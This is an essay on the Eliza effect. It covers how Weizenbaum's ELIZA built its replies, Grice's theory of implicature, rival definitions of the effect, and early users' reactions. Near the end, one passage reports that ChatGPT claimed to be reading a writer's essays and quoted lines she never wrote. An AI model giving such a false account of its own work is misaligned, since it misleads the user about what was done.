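# The Eliza effect: why people read meaning and intent into machine-generated text, and whether Grice's cooperative principle explains it

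## How ELIZA produced its replies and how Grice explained conversation

The Eliza effect is the tendency to read more meaning, intent or understanding into a program's text than the text warrants, even when the reader knows a program wrote it. The name comes from ELIZA, a conversational program that Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT between 1964 and 1966. Although ELIZA produced its replies by looking for keywords in a typed sentence and rearranging the user's own words, some users felt it understood them.

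One explanation draws on the British philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation assume their partner is cooperating and supply whatever beliefs and intentions would make the partner's remarks sensible. People who make the same assumption about a program will find intentions in its text whether or not the program has any.

### The program and its script

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) describes a program with two parts. ELIZA proper was a general mechanism for taking sentences apart and putting the pieces together in a new order. Everything specific to one kind of conversation was in a script, a list of words and sentence patterns that anyone could edit without changing the program. Scripts existed in Welsh and German as well as English. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion*, because users could teach it to speak better,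 as she was taught. The script that became famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words into questions. As Shrager notes in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021), the name ELIZA has come to mean ELIZA running DOCTOR.

The user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to MIT's shared computer. The program read it from left to right and looked up each word in the script's list of keywords. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords, so most words in most sentences matched nothing.

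A sentence may contain several keywords, so each could have a rank, and ELIZA responded to the one ranked highest. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", in which both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. A program that chose the leftmost keyword would print something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who talk about everybody, nobody or always usually have one person or event in mind, so the reply becomes "Who in particular are you thinking of". In the published DOCTOR script, "everybody" has rank 2, "dream" 3, "alike" 10 and "computer" 50, so a phrase that mentions a computer gets a question such as "Do computers worry you" whatever else it contains.

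The program also used punctuation to narrow the text, so it only ever transformed a single phrase. When it came to a comma or full stop, it discarded the rest of the input if it had already found a keyword. Otherwise, it discarded everything up to that point and went on.

After selecting a keyword, the program tried that keyword's decomposition rules in order until one matched. Each rule is a pattern with gaps, such as Weizenbaum's (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence "It seems that you hate me" fits this pattern and splits into four parts: "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule "What makes you think I 3 you" keeps only the third part and produces "What makes you think I hate you". The last decomposition rule in a list could be loose enough to match any sentence containing the keyword.

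To explain the principle, Weizenbaum imagined a foreigner with a good ear but very little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am". Wishing to seem interested, he replies "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He has repeated sounds he did not understand, and the same method would have worked equally well whatever had followed "I am".

Such replies need the right pronouns, so the program changed "my" to "your", "me" to "you", and "you" to "I" during the first reading, before it applied any pattern. It made these swaps regardless of the rest of the sentence.

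Most decomposition rules had several reassembly rules attached, and the program used them in turn, keeping count of which one it had used last. DOCTOR's script has a pattern for "my" followed later by a word labeled "family", such as "mother" or "father", with four possible replies. The pattern applied four times in the dialogue that Weizenbaum printed with the article, and the user got the replies in the order they appear in the script: "Tell me more about your family", "Who else in your family takes care of you", "Your father" and "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". This fixed order made the conversation seem to move from the family in general to one troubling member of it.

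ELIZA had two ways to reply to an input with no keyword. The simpler was to use a stock remark that suited almost any moment. DOCTOR had four of these. The first expressed some doubt about what the user meant, and the second was "Please go on". The other two asked what the user's last remark brought to mind and whether the user had strong feelings about discussing such matters.

The other was the memory rule. In DOCTOR, whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a phrase, the program used one of four special templates to turn a copy of the phrase into a remark, which it put in a queue before composing its ordinary reply. Later, when an input contained no keyword, the program could print the oldest remark in the queue and delete it. Weizenbaum wrote only that this happened when "a certain counting mechanism" was in a particular state, and he never published the code. In 2021 Jeff Shrager,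 who had written a popular imitation of ELIZA in the 1970s, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of it among Weizenbaum's papers. Shrager reports that the mechanism is a counter that runs repeatedly from 1 to 4, and that the program uses the queue only when the counter is at 4. Hay's *A Certain Counting Mechanism* corrects Weizenbaum's statement that the program chose among the four memory templates at random. The code chooses the template by a calculation on the last word of the input, so the same conversation always produces the same replies.

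### Two replies, step by step

Weizenbaum works through the input "You are very helpful". The keyword is "you". During the first reading the program replaces it with "I", so the text that it goes on to analyse is "I are very helpful". The first pattern on the list for "you" requires the words "I remind you of", and serves for sentences such as "You remind me of my uncle". It fails. The second pattern is (0 I ARE 0), which fits and divides the text into four parts:

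1. nothing, since no words come before "I"
2. "I"
3. "are"
4. "very helpful"

The first reassembly rule for this pattern is "What makes you think I am 4". The program replaces the 4 with the fourth part of the sentence and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The user never sees the ungrammatical "I are", because the template has its own "I am". The program then records that it has used this rule, so its reply to the next sentence of the same form will begin "Does it please you to believe I am". Both rules appear in the printed dialogue. When the user remarks that the program is not very aggressive, it prints "What makes you think I am not very aggressive". Two inputs later the user types "You are afraid of me", and it prints "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you". No step depends on what "helpful", "aggressive" or "afraid" means, so the program would have processed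 a nonsensical sentence such as "You are very triangular" in the same way.

The last exchange in the dialogue is the most impressive. After describing a father who is afraid of everybody, the user types "Bullies". The program's reply is a question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". It reads as if it came from an attentive listener who remembered an early remark and saw a pattern in how the men in the user's life behave.

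The program had prepared the question twelve inputs earlier, when it processed the user's third input, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". It found no keyword before the comma and discarded "Well". It then found "my", changed it to "your", and changed "me" to "you", which left "your boyfriend made you come here". Because "my" was the top keyword, the program applied the memory rule to a copy of this text. The eventual reply shows that it used the fourth template, "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your 3", where 3 stands for whatever followed "your". It put the completed question in the queue. For its immediate reply, the program tried the family pattern, which failed because "boyfriend" has no family label, and then used a looser pattern that produced "Your boyfriend made you come here".

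The user typed more sentences with "my", about her mother and father, and the program added remarks based on them to the queue behind the first. It printed none of these remarks during the first fourteen inputs, because each input contained a keyword. The fifteenth, "Bullies", did not. In Weizenbaum's source code, a counter starts at 1, increases by one with each input and returns to 1 after 4, so it was at 4 for the third, seventh, eleventh and fifteenth inputs. Because the counter was at 4 and the queue was not empty, the program printed the oldest remark in the queue, the one about the boyfriend. If the user had typed "Bullies" one turn sooner or later, the program would have printed the first of its stock remarks, "I am not sure I understand you fully".

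This dialogue is poor evidence of how people talked to ELIZA. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed it for the article or heavily edited a real conversation. ELIZA's replies still show what its rules could do, since they do not depend on such editing. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) ran the recovered code on an emulated IBM computer of the period, using the published script and the user's side of the dialogue. The program reproduced the published conversation, including the answer to "Bullies", except in two places. Both involve a rule that the article describes but the recovered version lacks.

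### Why the program played a therapist

DOCTOR plays a therapist in the school of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who reflected patients' statements back to them and left the interpreting to them. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of two-person conversation in which one person can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In a later interview, which Lane and colleagues quote, Weizenbaum similarly said that when a psychiatrist asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, nobody wonders how such a clever man can be so ignorant.

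The role also allowed the program to avoid assertions. Nearly everything DOCTOR says is a question, a request to continue or a repetition of what the user has just typed, and such remarks can hardly be false. A script for a travel agent or a history teacher would have had to contain facts, and users would have caught the mistakes. Weizenbaum conceded that DOCTOR did make some assumptions about the world. The rule that answers "Everybody hates me" by asking for a particular person relies on a guess about how people use the word "everybody". But Weizenbaum made that guess, and the program could not check it. It stored only a few of the users' phrases, in its memory queue, and could draw no conclusions from anything they typed. Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not the ability to keep a conversation going.

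People also keep conversations going without fully understanding each other. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, cites Weizenbaum's comparison with a cocktail party, where a guest who has not really followed a remark can still give a response that seems appropriate. Weizenbaum did not consider this cheating, and he thought it was necessary even in serious discussion because people cannot probe every remark to the limit.

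In the boat ride example, Weizenbaum stressed that the patient is the one who assumes a purpose, and that whether the assumption is correct is a separate question. The assumption preserves the patient's sense of being heard. Weizenbaum made this point only about psychiatric interviews, but Grice, in lectures at Harvard the year after the ELIZA article, argued that such assumptions govern conversation in general.

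### Speaker meaning and sentence meaning

Grice's account of conversation depends on his account of meaning, which he had begun ten years earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) starts from two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the spots really mean measles, the patient has measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. The three rings mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake while half the seats were empty, because that is what a conductor means by them. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second kind, which includes the meaning of words, nonnatural.

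Grice first proposed that to mean something is to intend to produce a belief in somebody. This definition is too broad. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to believe that the other man did it, but means nothing by the handkerchief. Because the murderer hides his intention, Grice added that the person must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. The definition was still too broad. When Herod has the head of John the Baptist brought to Salome on a dish, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but he is showing her this rather than telling her.

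Grice used a further pair of cases to find the missing condition. In the first, someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would rouse Mr X's suspicions even if he found it by accident. In the second, the same person draws a picture of the scene instead. A drawing proves nothing by itself, so Mr X will believe what it shows only if he thinks the person is trying to inform him and not just doodling. The drawing therefore means something in Grice's sense, while the photograph does not. Grice concluded that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This recognition must also give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. If a man automatically blushed whenever he recognised a certain grunt as an attempt to make him blush, the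 grunt would still not mean anything.

Speaker meaning is what a particular person means on a particular occasion, while sentence meaning is what the words mean by the conventions of the language. The two can easily differ. If someone learns that a friend has betrayed their secret to a business rival and calls him "a fine friend", the sentence expresses praise, but the speaker means the opposite.

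Grice was inclined to regard speaker meaning as more basic than sentence meaning, though he admitted that this was controversial. On this view, words mean what they do because of what people generally intend when they use them. Some cases, such as traffic lights, fit this view awkwardly. A light turning red means that traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to pick out a person who meant this by that particular change. Grice thought that the light's meaning still involved somebody's intentions in the background. Machine-generated text raises a difficulty for this view, because a sentence on a screen can have a clear sentence meaning even when it is uncertain whether anyone meant anything by it.

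### The cooperative principle and its maxims

In *Logic and Conversation*, the published version of one of the 1967 lectures, Grice (1975) describes two people discussing a mutual friend who has recently started work in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and has not been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but may convey that he is the sort to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice introduced the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it.

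To explain how a hearer gets from what someone said to what they conveyed, Grice proposed that conversations are to some degree joint efforts. Participants recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they all accept, and expect one another to follow the cooperative principle, which is to make each contribution what that purpose or direction requires at that point. Grice placed four groups of more specific maxims under this principle and compared each group with what people expect of someone helping with a practical task.

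| Group | What it asks of a speaker | Parallel in a practical task |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange calls for, and no more | Someone who needs four screws expects four, not two or six |
| Quality | Try to say what is true; leave out what you believe false or have no good evidence for | Someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | Someone in the middle of mixing a cake does not expect a book |
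| Manner | Be clear: brief and orderly, without obscurity or ambiguity | A helper makes plain what he is doing and gets on with it |

People can cooperate in this sense without being kind or sharing interests. Two people may work together on a broken-down car while each plans to drive off in it and leave the other behind. The common purpose can also be vague. When neighbours chat over a garden wall, it may be only that each takes up, for the moment, whatever interests the other. Grice called his formulation a first approximation. The maxims assume that the purpose of talk is to exchange information efficiently, which he acknowledged was too narrow. He also found "Be relevant" especially hard to spell out, though many of his examples rely on it.

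Grice also asked what entitles hearers to expect speakers to cooperate. One answer, which he found adequate but dull, is that people do behave this way, because they learned to as children and never lost the habit. He gave up another answer, that the parties have a sort of contract, because quarrels and letters do not fit it. He wanted to show that the practice is rational, since anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, or about influencing others and being influenced, has an interest in conversations that follow the principle. He was not certain that this could be established. Which answer is right makes some difference, because a childhood habit might operate even where there is no rational case for it.

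Grice distinguished four ways in which speakers fall short of the maxims. In the first, a speaker quietly violates a maxim, as a liar does, and is likely to mislead the hearer. In the second, the speaker opts out and makes it plain that they will not cooperate, for example by saying "My lips are sealed." In the third, the speaker faces a clash between two maxims. Suppose a traveller planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives, and the reply is "Somewhere in the South of France". This is less than the traveller needs, but a more exact answer would have been a guess, so the traveller gathers that the speaker does not know the town.

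Finally, a speaker may flout a maxim, which means breaking it so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a letter about a pupil who has applied for a post in philosophy. The letter says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The teacher has not opted out, since he chose to write, and he must know more about his own pupil and that the reader wants more. The reader can make sense of the letter only by supposing that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and would rather not put it in writing. In another example, someone at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X an old bag, and after an appalled silence another guest says how delightful the weather has been. The reply has no connection with the insult, so everyone present understands that the guest thinks the insult should not be discussed.

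In the last two cases, a letter says too little and a remark changes the subject. On Grice's account, the hearer still assumes that the speaker is cooperating at some level and looks for a thought that would explain the lapse, although it might be evidence of incompetence or inattention.

### Working out an implicature

A driver is standing beside a car that has plainly come to a halt and tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. Taken strictly, the reply gives the position of a building. The driver will understand that he can probably buy petrol there. Grice's general pattern for such inferences, with this case filled in, runs as follows:

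1. The passer-by has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that he has stopped following the maxims, or at any rate the cooperative principle.
3. His remark would be irrelevant unless he thought that the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell.
4. He knows that the driver can see that this supposition is necessary, and knows that the driver knows that he knows it.
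5. He has done nothing to stop the driver from thinking it.
6. So he intends the driver to think that the garage may be open and selling petrol, or is at least willing to let him think so. This is what he has implicated.

To follow these steps, the driver needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the setting and some background knowledge, such as that garages sell petrol and keep opening hours. He also has to assume that the passer-by shares all of this. The second step, the presumption of cooperation, matters most. If the driver believed that the man was rehearsing a speech, or was a tourist reading aloud from a phrase book, he would still understand the sentence and might even walk round the corner to look. But he would have no grounds for concluding anything about what the man thought of the garage's opening hours. The remaining steps ascribe states of mind to the passer-by: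 he believes something about the garage, knows what the driver can work out, and intends, or is at least willing, for the driver to draw that conclusion.

Grice allowed that hearers may grasp an implicature at once, by intuition, without consciously reciting such an argument. But an argument of this form must be able to replace the intuition; otherwise, the implicature is not conversational. In his earlier article on meaning, he had also denied wanting to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". The pattern therefore mainly sets out what would justify a hearer's conclusion. The maxims alone do not settle whether anything like it goes on in a hearer's head, which is a question for psychology.

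An implicature has some further properties that sentence meaning lacks. The speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as the passer-by would if he added that the garage had closed for the night. It can be false when what the speaker said is true, since the garage may be where he said but have no petrol. It is also often indeterminate, because the hearer is looking for a supposition that would make the remark consistent with the cooperative principle, and there are often several. The remark about the bank clerk and prison has at least two readings, which give quite different pictures of the man and his colleagues. Grice accepted that the list of possible explanations may be open, so a hearer determined to find a sensible one has many possibilities to consider.

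### How a large language model differs from ELIZA

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which contain no script. A large language model is a program with adjustable numerical values, often many billions of them. During training on a large amount of text, an automatic procedure changes these values little by little until the program becomes good at predicting what comes next. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might follow. To produce a reply, it takes the conversation so far, selects one of the likely fragments, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on judgements of which answers are better, so that it tends to continue a question with a useful reply. Nobody writes the model's sentences in advance, and tracing one back to its causes is a research problem,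 whereas Weizenbaum wrote every template in DOCTOR and could say which one had produced a given sentence. The model also doesn't need the role of a therapist to excuse a lack of knowledge, since it can answer a remark about a boat ride with accurate information about boats. If a user typed "Bullies" after the same fourteen inputs, the model would calculate its reply from text that included the father and the boyfriend, regardless of when in the conversation the word came.

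## What counts as the Eliza effect

### The name and its definitions

It is unclear who first used the term "Eliza effect". IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* credits Weizenbaum, while other accounts credit Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.2*, traces the name to computer scientists, who wanted a term for a mistake they kept seeing. ELIZA's users saw something like a coherent dialogue and assumed the program must be very complex. Some thought it could understand anything a person might type.

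The term's first appearance in print is also uncertain. Historians of the program place it in online forums by 1991 and believe that people had been using it for decades by then. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang published as a paperback in 1983, has an entry for *ELIZA effect* that may be older than the forum posts. According to its *Revision History*, the editors left the file almost untouched for seven years, then expanded it and merged in about 80 per cent of the 1983 book. The entry could come from the old text, or it could have been added in the expansion, around 1990.

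The entry covers much more than reactions to chatbots. It defines the effect as the human tendency to attach associations to terms from prior experience. Nothing about the symbol "+" makes it especially suitable for addition, but people already associate it with adding, and a programming language designer can take advantage of that. The editors approve of the effect in this setting but warn that in AI it can hide a system's serious shortcomings, because people give its words meanings "which the computer never put there".

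The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a narrower definition in 1995 and described the term as already "generally known". Dillon's *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* quotes his definition, which says that people are prone to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers have strung together. Hofstadter gives the trivial example of someone who thinks a cash machine is grateful for a deposit because its screen shows "THANK YOU", which Harkness (2017) repeats in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*.

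Hofstadter was mainly worried about descriptions of AI research. One program had supposedly made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. Its developers had given it a short list of assertions, such as that the pressure in a beaker was greater than the pressure in a vial, and it had no other information about what the words meant. Readers who picture the water and the metal supply the physics themselves, and they can mistakenly credit the program with understanding it without ever using the program.

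Turkle's definition, by contrast, requires interaction. Berry and Ciston (2024), who belong to a team studying ELIZA's archives, report that she used the term for the way people treat a program that responds to them as if it were cleverer than it is. Turkle thought that even very slight interactivity was enough to make us project our own complexity onto a program. Unlike Hofstadter's definition, hers would cover a chess program that never prints a word. Someone can also treat a program as intelligent without believing that it is, whereas reading understanding into a text sounds more like forming a belief.

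Weizenbaum himself gave the strongest description of the effect in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers often quote the phrase as a definition, but he was reporting what had alarmed him. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite good evidence against it. To show that a user of ELIZA was deluded, we would need to know what the user believed, and we can't tell that from a transcript of someone typing about their troubles.

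Dillon objects that such definitions treat the problem as the public's. Hofstadter called the distortion inadvertent, but conceded that AI researchers want to brag about their programs and benefit when readers draw generous conclusions. Dillon concludes that researchers use the effect deliberately. She finds the same conflict in Weizenbaum, who wanted to dispel ELIZA's magic but gave the program a woman's name and compared its users to teachers. She also cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised "wishful mnemonics", the hopeful names researchers give to what their programs do. Her examples show that developers' language encourages the effect. It is harder to establish from their prose whether they intend this, and a definition of the effect doesn't need to settle that.

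The definition used so far keeps Hofstadter's comparison between what people read into a text and what is warranted, but widens "understanding" to include meaning and intent. It also adds that the reader may know that a program wrote the text.

### Six things that people call the Eliza effect

Writers use the term "Eliza effect" for at least six different reactions. These reactions often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a person can have any one of them without the others.

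| Reaction | A case where it occurs alone |
|---|---|
| Taking the text as meaningful | A customer reads "THANK YOU" on a cash machine as an English expression of thanks and does not suppose that anyone is thanking them |
| Taking the text as intended | A user sees a row of unreadable characters and supposes that the program printed it on purpose, as a signal |
| Crediting the program with understanding | A newspaper reader who has never seen a program's output believes that it grasps what heat is |
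| Crediting the program with feeling or consciousness | Someone suspects that a program that prints only gibberish can suffer, much as a newborn baby can suffer without understanding a word |
| Behaving socially towards the program | A user types "please" out of habit, before the program has printed anything |
| Mistaking the program for a human | An office worker believes that a colleague is typing the replies and has no opinion about any program |

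Taking the text as meaningful is the sense closest to the Jargon File's. In *Talk to me*, a paper on interactive art, Cleland also uses the name for the way people attribute meaning to the content of an interaction. But finding meaning in a program's sentences may not be a mistake. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentence about the capital of Spain can be true even if the chatbot has no mind, a view that other philosophers dispute. ELIZA's users added more than the meaning of the sentences. DOCTOR's question after "Bullies" is, in plain English, whether one thing has to do with another, so a user who finds in it a theory about the men in her life is adding something that the words do not contain.

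Users who attribute intent to a program can also be partly right. Weizenbaum intended DOCTOR to ask users to name a particular person whenever they complained about "everybody". A user who sees a purpose behind that question is wrong only if she thinks somebody formed that purpose in response to her.

Mistaking a program for a human is a different kind of error from the others. Wardrip-Fruin retells a well-known story in which a vice-president, thinking he is writing to a subordinate, types a request to use the computer that morning. ELIZA responds with questions. When he explains that his prospective customers have never seen a demonstration of the system, ELIZA's reply is a question about whether this means very much to him, and after one more such reply he calls the exchange ridiculous. The story exists in many versions and is weak evidence, but it illustrates the difference. The vice-president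 doesn't feel understood, and he has no exaggerated view of ELIZA because he doesn't know he is using it.

A better-documented case is a chatbot modelled on ELIZA that the computer scientist Mark Humphrys put on the Internet in 1989. In *How my program passed the Turing Test*, Humphrys (2008) says its conversations arguably passed Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. He attributes its success partly to its profanity and relentless aggression. People can also make the opposite mistake and take a person for a machine. Hofstadter once held a typed conversation with NICOLAI, which he believed to be a program, but *The problem with NICOLAI* records that the replies came from people, who gave an occasional dumb answer as a trick.

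Such cases involve deception, or an accident with the same result, and they end when the person learns the truth. Weizenbaum was interested in them, and *How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* quotes his 1966 proposal for experiments in which subjects would find it credible that a human was typing in another room. Those experiments could not have explained why people who knew about the program still responded to it as they did. IEEE Spectrum conflates the two kinds of case when it describes the Eliza effect as a simulation of intelligence that was enough to fool people. If a user knows what ELIZA is, any error she makes must be about something else.

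### Three borderline cases

Someone who says a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees usually means that it will keep the heating on until the room is that warm. The remark is true, and the speaker doesn't mean that the thermostat has feelings. Stone and Stojnić point out that people also say a medical test or a computer search "found" something. They call this usage "metaphorical attribution", a term from the philosopher John Searle. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, similarly remarked that psychological terms were convenient for describing a mechanism, although he meant only mechanical action.

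Saying that a thermostat "wants" something is a metaphor, not the Eliza effect. Even someone who sincerely believed it would only be anthropomorphizing, since a thermostat produces no text to read. But a phrase that its writer uses as harmless shorthand can still produce the Eliza effect in a reader. Hofstadter considered the defence that AI researchers spoke of programs' "analogies" only to avoid clumsy phrases, and replied that even sophisticated readers misunderstood this usage.

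People who confide in ELIZA while knowing what it is are harder to classify. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* relates how Weizenbaum saw one person after another reveal intimate details to the program. He took this as clear evidence that people were conversing with it as if it were a person. But people also confide in diaries, and they want privacy while they write. A user might treat "Tell me more about your family" as a useful prompt, like the questions printed in some diaries, and benefit from answering it. She would show the Eliza effect only if she took the question as a sign of interest or thought the program had understood her answer. Confiding in the program is therefore compatible with the effect but does not prove it. The same is true of asking to be left alone with it, as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

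Janet Murray, a scholar of digital narrative, described ELIZA in 1997 as a dramatic character and Weizenbaum as a kind of playwright. In Wardrip-Fruin's summary of her account, users suspend disbelief as a theatre audience does. He credits her with noticing what earlier critics had missed, that people enjoy talking to ELIZA. A user who is only playing along imagines an attentive therapist without believing there is one, so she makes no error and the effect as defined here does not occur. Stone and Stojnić use the term more broadly. They accept that the effect "has its place" in interactive art and games, where designers use it to make simple programs absorbing.

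The comparison with fiction is limited because DOCTOR, unlike a novel, builds its replies from what users tell it about their real lives. A user may start by playing along and end up changing her mind about her father because she thinks "the doctor" saw a connection. She is then relying on an understanding that the program does not have, whatever she would say if asked about it.

### When an attribution is an error

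"Than is warranted" can mean warranted by the evidence a user has or by the facts about the program. A user in 1966 who had seen only a few good exchanges might have believed that the program understood him. He knew that a program was responsible but nothing about keywords or templates, and no machine had ever answered him so aptly. His belief was false, but it was not a foolish inference from what he had seen. Hofstadter measured attributions against the facts. He wrote that when one looks closely at what a program has done, the achievement shrinks and shrinks. By that standard the user read too much into the text, even if he reasoned well. Calling him deluded goes further, because it implies that he ignored evidence against his belief.

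ELIZA's whole mechanism is known, and the program fails Weizenbaum's test of drawing valid conclusions. Passing it does not require absolute understanding, which Weizenbaum argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) is impossible for humans and machines alike. He held that whether a level of understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation. DOCTOR was adequate for keeping a conversation going, but users who felt that it grasped their troubles were crediting it with something more.

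*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for estimating how likely a system is to be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience, such as sensations or emotions felt from its own point of view. Experts disagree about what produces consciousness, so the researchers modelled 13 "stances" separately. Some are scientific theories, and others are informal, such as the view that a system is conscious if it seems like a person when one interacts with it. Each stance gives weight to some of 20 general features, including attention and self-modelling. Many of these are difficult to observe directly, so the model infers them from 206 more specific indicators, most of which experts rated for each system. The model starts with a prior probability that the system is conscious, then raises or lowers that probability according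 to the ratings.

On every stance, the evidence was strongly against ELIZA being conscious. The combined evidence was very strongly in favour of consciousness in humans and strongly in favour in chickens. For the large language models of 2024 it was against, but much less decisively than for ELIZA, and on some stances it was in favour. Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about the exact probabilities. Some indicators also require judgement, since an expert who rates whether a system has preferences must first decide what counts as really having one. That decision matters a good deal for a chatbot that can discuss its preferences at length, though hardly at all for ELIZA.

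By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open theorems, which raises the separate question of what it means to say that they understand something. Suppose a mathematician works through a proof with a chatbot and says that the chatbot understands the argument. She may mean that it can explain why each step follows, find a gap, and adapt the method to a similar problem. If it does these things reliably, her remark is warranted, and the chatbot also does well on Weizenbaum's test of drawing valid conclusions. If she means that it experiences the satisfaction of seeing why the theorem is true, its success is much weaker evidence for her claim. Anyone who says that she has fallen for the Eliza effect must establish which of these she meant and then argue that the chatbot lacks it.

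Knowing that the chatbot is "only" a program doesn't supply this argument. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that a program's magic crumbles away once somebody explains its workings plainly enough. The explanation of ELIZA was complete, and it contained no step at which the program could have understood anything. Describing a large language model as a next-word predictor doesn't explain what it has to compute to predict well. *Against LLM Reductionism* makes the related point that as developers enlarged these models, the models became capable of tasks that earlier ones could not do at all, although their design and training stayed essentially the same. A model's architecture and training process are therefore a poor guide to what it can do. People can also be biased in the opposite direction. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how people repeatedly stop regarding a task as evidence of intelligence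 once a machine has performed it, and anyone who does this will find every attribution excessive.

Hofstadter still uses the term against people who see consciousness in chatbots. In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published one of Hofstadter's letters in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter had received dozens of emails full of excited passages about recursion and awakening that language models had helped to write. He warned his correspondent about "the power of the Eliza effect on intelligent humans". He explained that the models had absorbed thousands of science fiction stories about conscious robots, and that the passages sounded to him like regurgitations of those stories.

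A model trained on those stories could produce such passages whether or not it was conscious, so there is good reason to distrust them as evidence. This is not evidence that the model lacks consciousness, and it doesn't affect whether a model can follow a proof. Hofstadter's scepticism did not come from a low opinion of the technology. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* discusses a 2023 podcast in which he said that watching his core beliefs collapse was traumatic and that he expected AI to eclipse human beings soon.

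It is risky to assume either that AI systems are conscious or that they are not. Shiller and colleagues point out that people who wrongly believe AI systems are conscious may give them consideration at the expense of humans and animals, while people who wrongly deny it may harm beings whose welfare matters.

Some attributions can be checked without a theory of consciousness or understanding. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked it to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would judge them by reading them, as an editor would, and called the first "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word and quoted lines that it claimed had stuck with it. She had not written those lines, and the program had not retrieved the essays.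 DOCTOR asserted almost nothing, but ChatGPT gave a detailed and false account of what it was doing, so a user could overestimate it just by believing what it printed.

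## What ELIZA's users did in the 1960s

Most claims about how people reacted to ELIZA go back to a few sentences that Weizenbaum published in 1966, 1967 and 1976. He was describing what he had seen at MIT, and he never ran an experiment on their reactions. Three researchers at a Boston hospital ran experiments with the program, and some of their subjects' conversations survive.

### Weizenbaum's own accounts

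The 1966 article covers this in one sentence near the end. Weizenbaum writes that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA, running the DOCTOR script, is not human. He does not say how many subjects he means, how long they had used the program, whether anything eventually convinced them, or clearly what they knew at the start. The sentence comes just after a question about what people would believe if the experimenter told them they were communicating with a machine. The subjects may have been told the truth and doubted it, or they may have assumed from the beginning that someone was typing. In both cases they mistook a program for a person, which is a different error from thinking that a program understands while knowing it is a program.

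Weizenbaum called this a striking form of Turing's test but didn't present it as a finding. He asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous, and suggested making ELIZA's performance worse in a controlled way to find the point at which subjects stop believing they have a human partner. He also wanted to know how much their belief depended on what the experimenter told them beforehand.

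A year later, Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* described the instructions that first-time users of DOCTOR received. Users had to imagine that they had a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend that they were talking to one, and stay in that role whatever happened. If they left it, the program's replies quickly got worse. These instructions make the users' behaviour much harder to interpret, because someone who typed out a personal problem and addressed the program as a doctor may have felt that it understood, but was also doing what the instructions required.

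The same article includes the story of the secretary, who had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for a long time and one day asked to talk to it. He writes that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". After typing a few sentences while he watched, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum called this an anecdote and thought it showed how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding.

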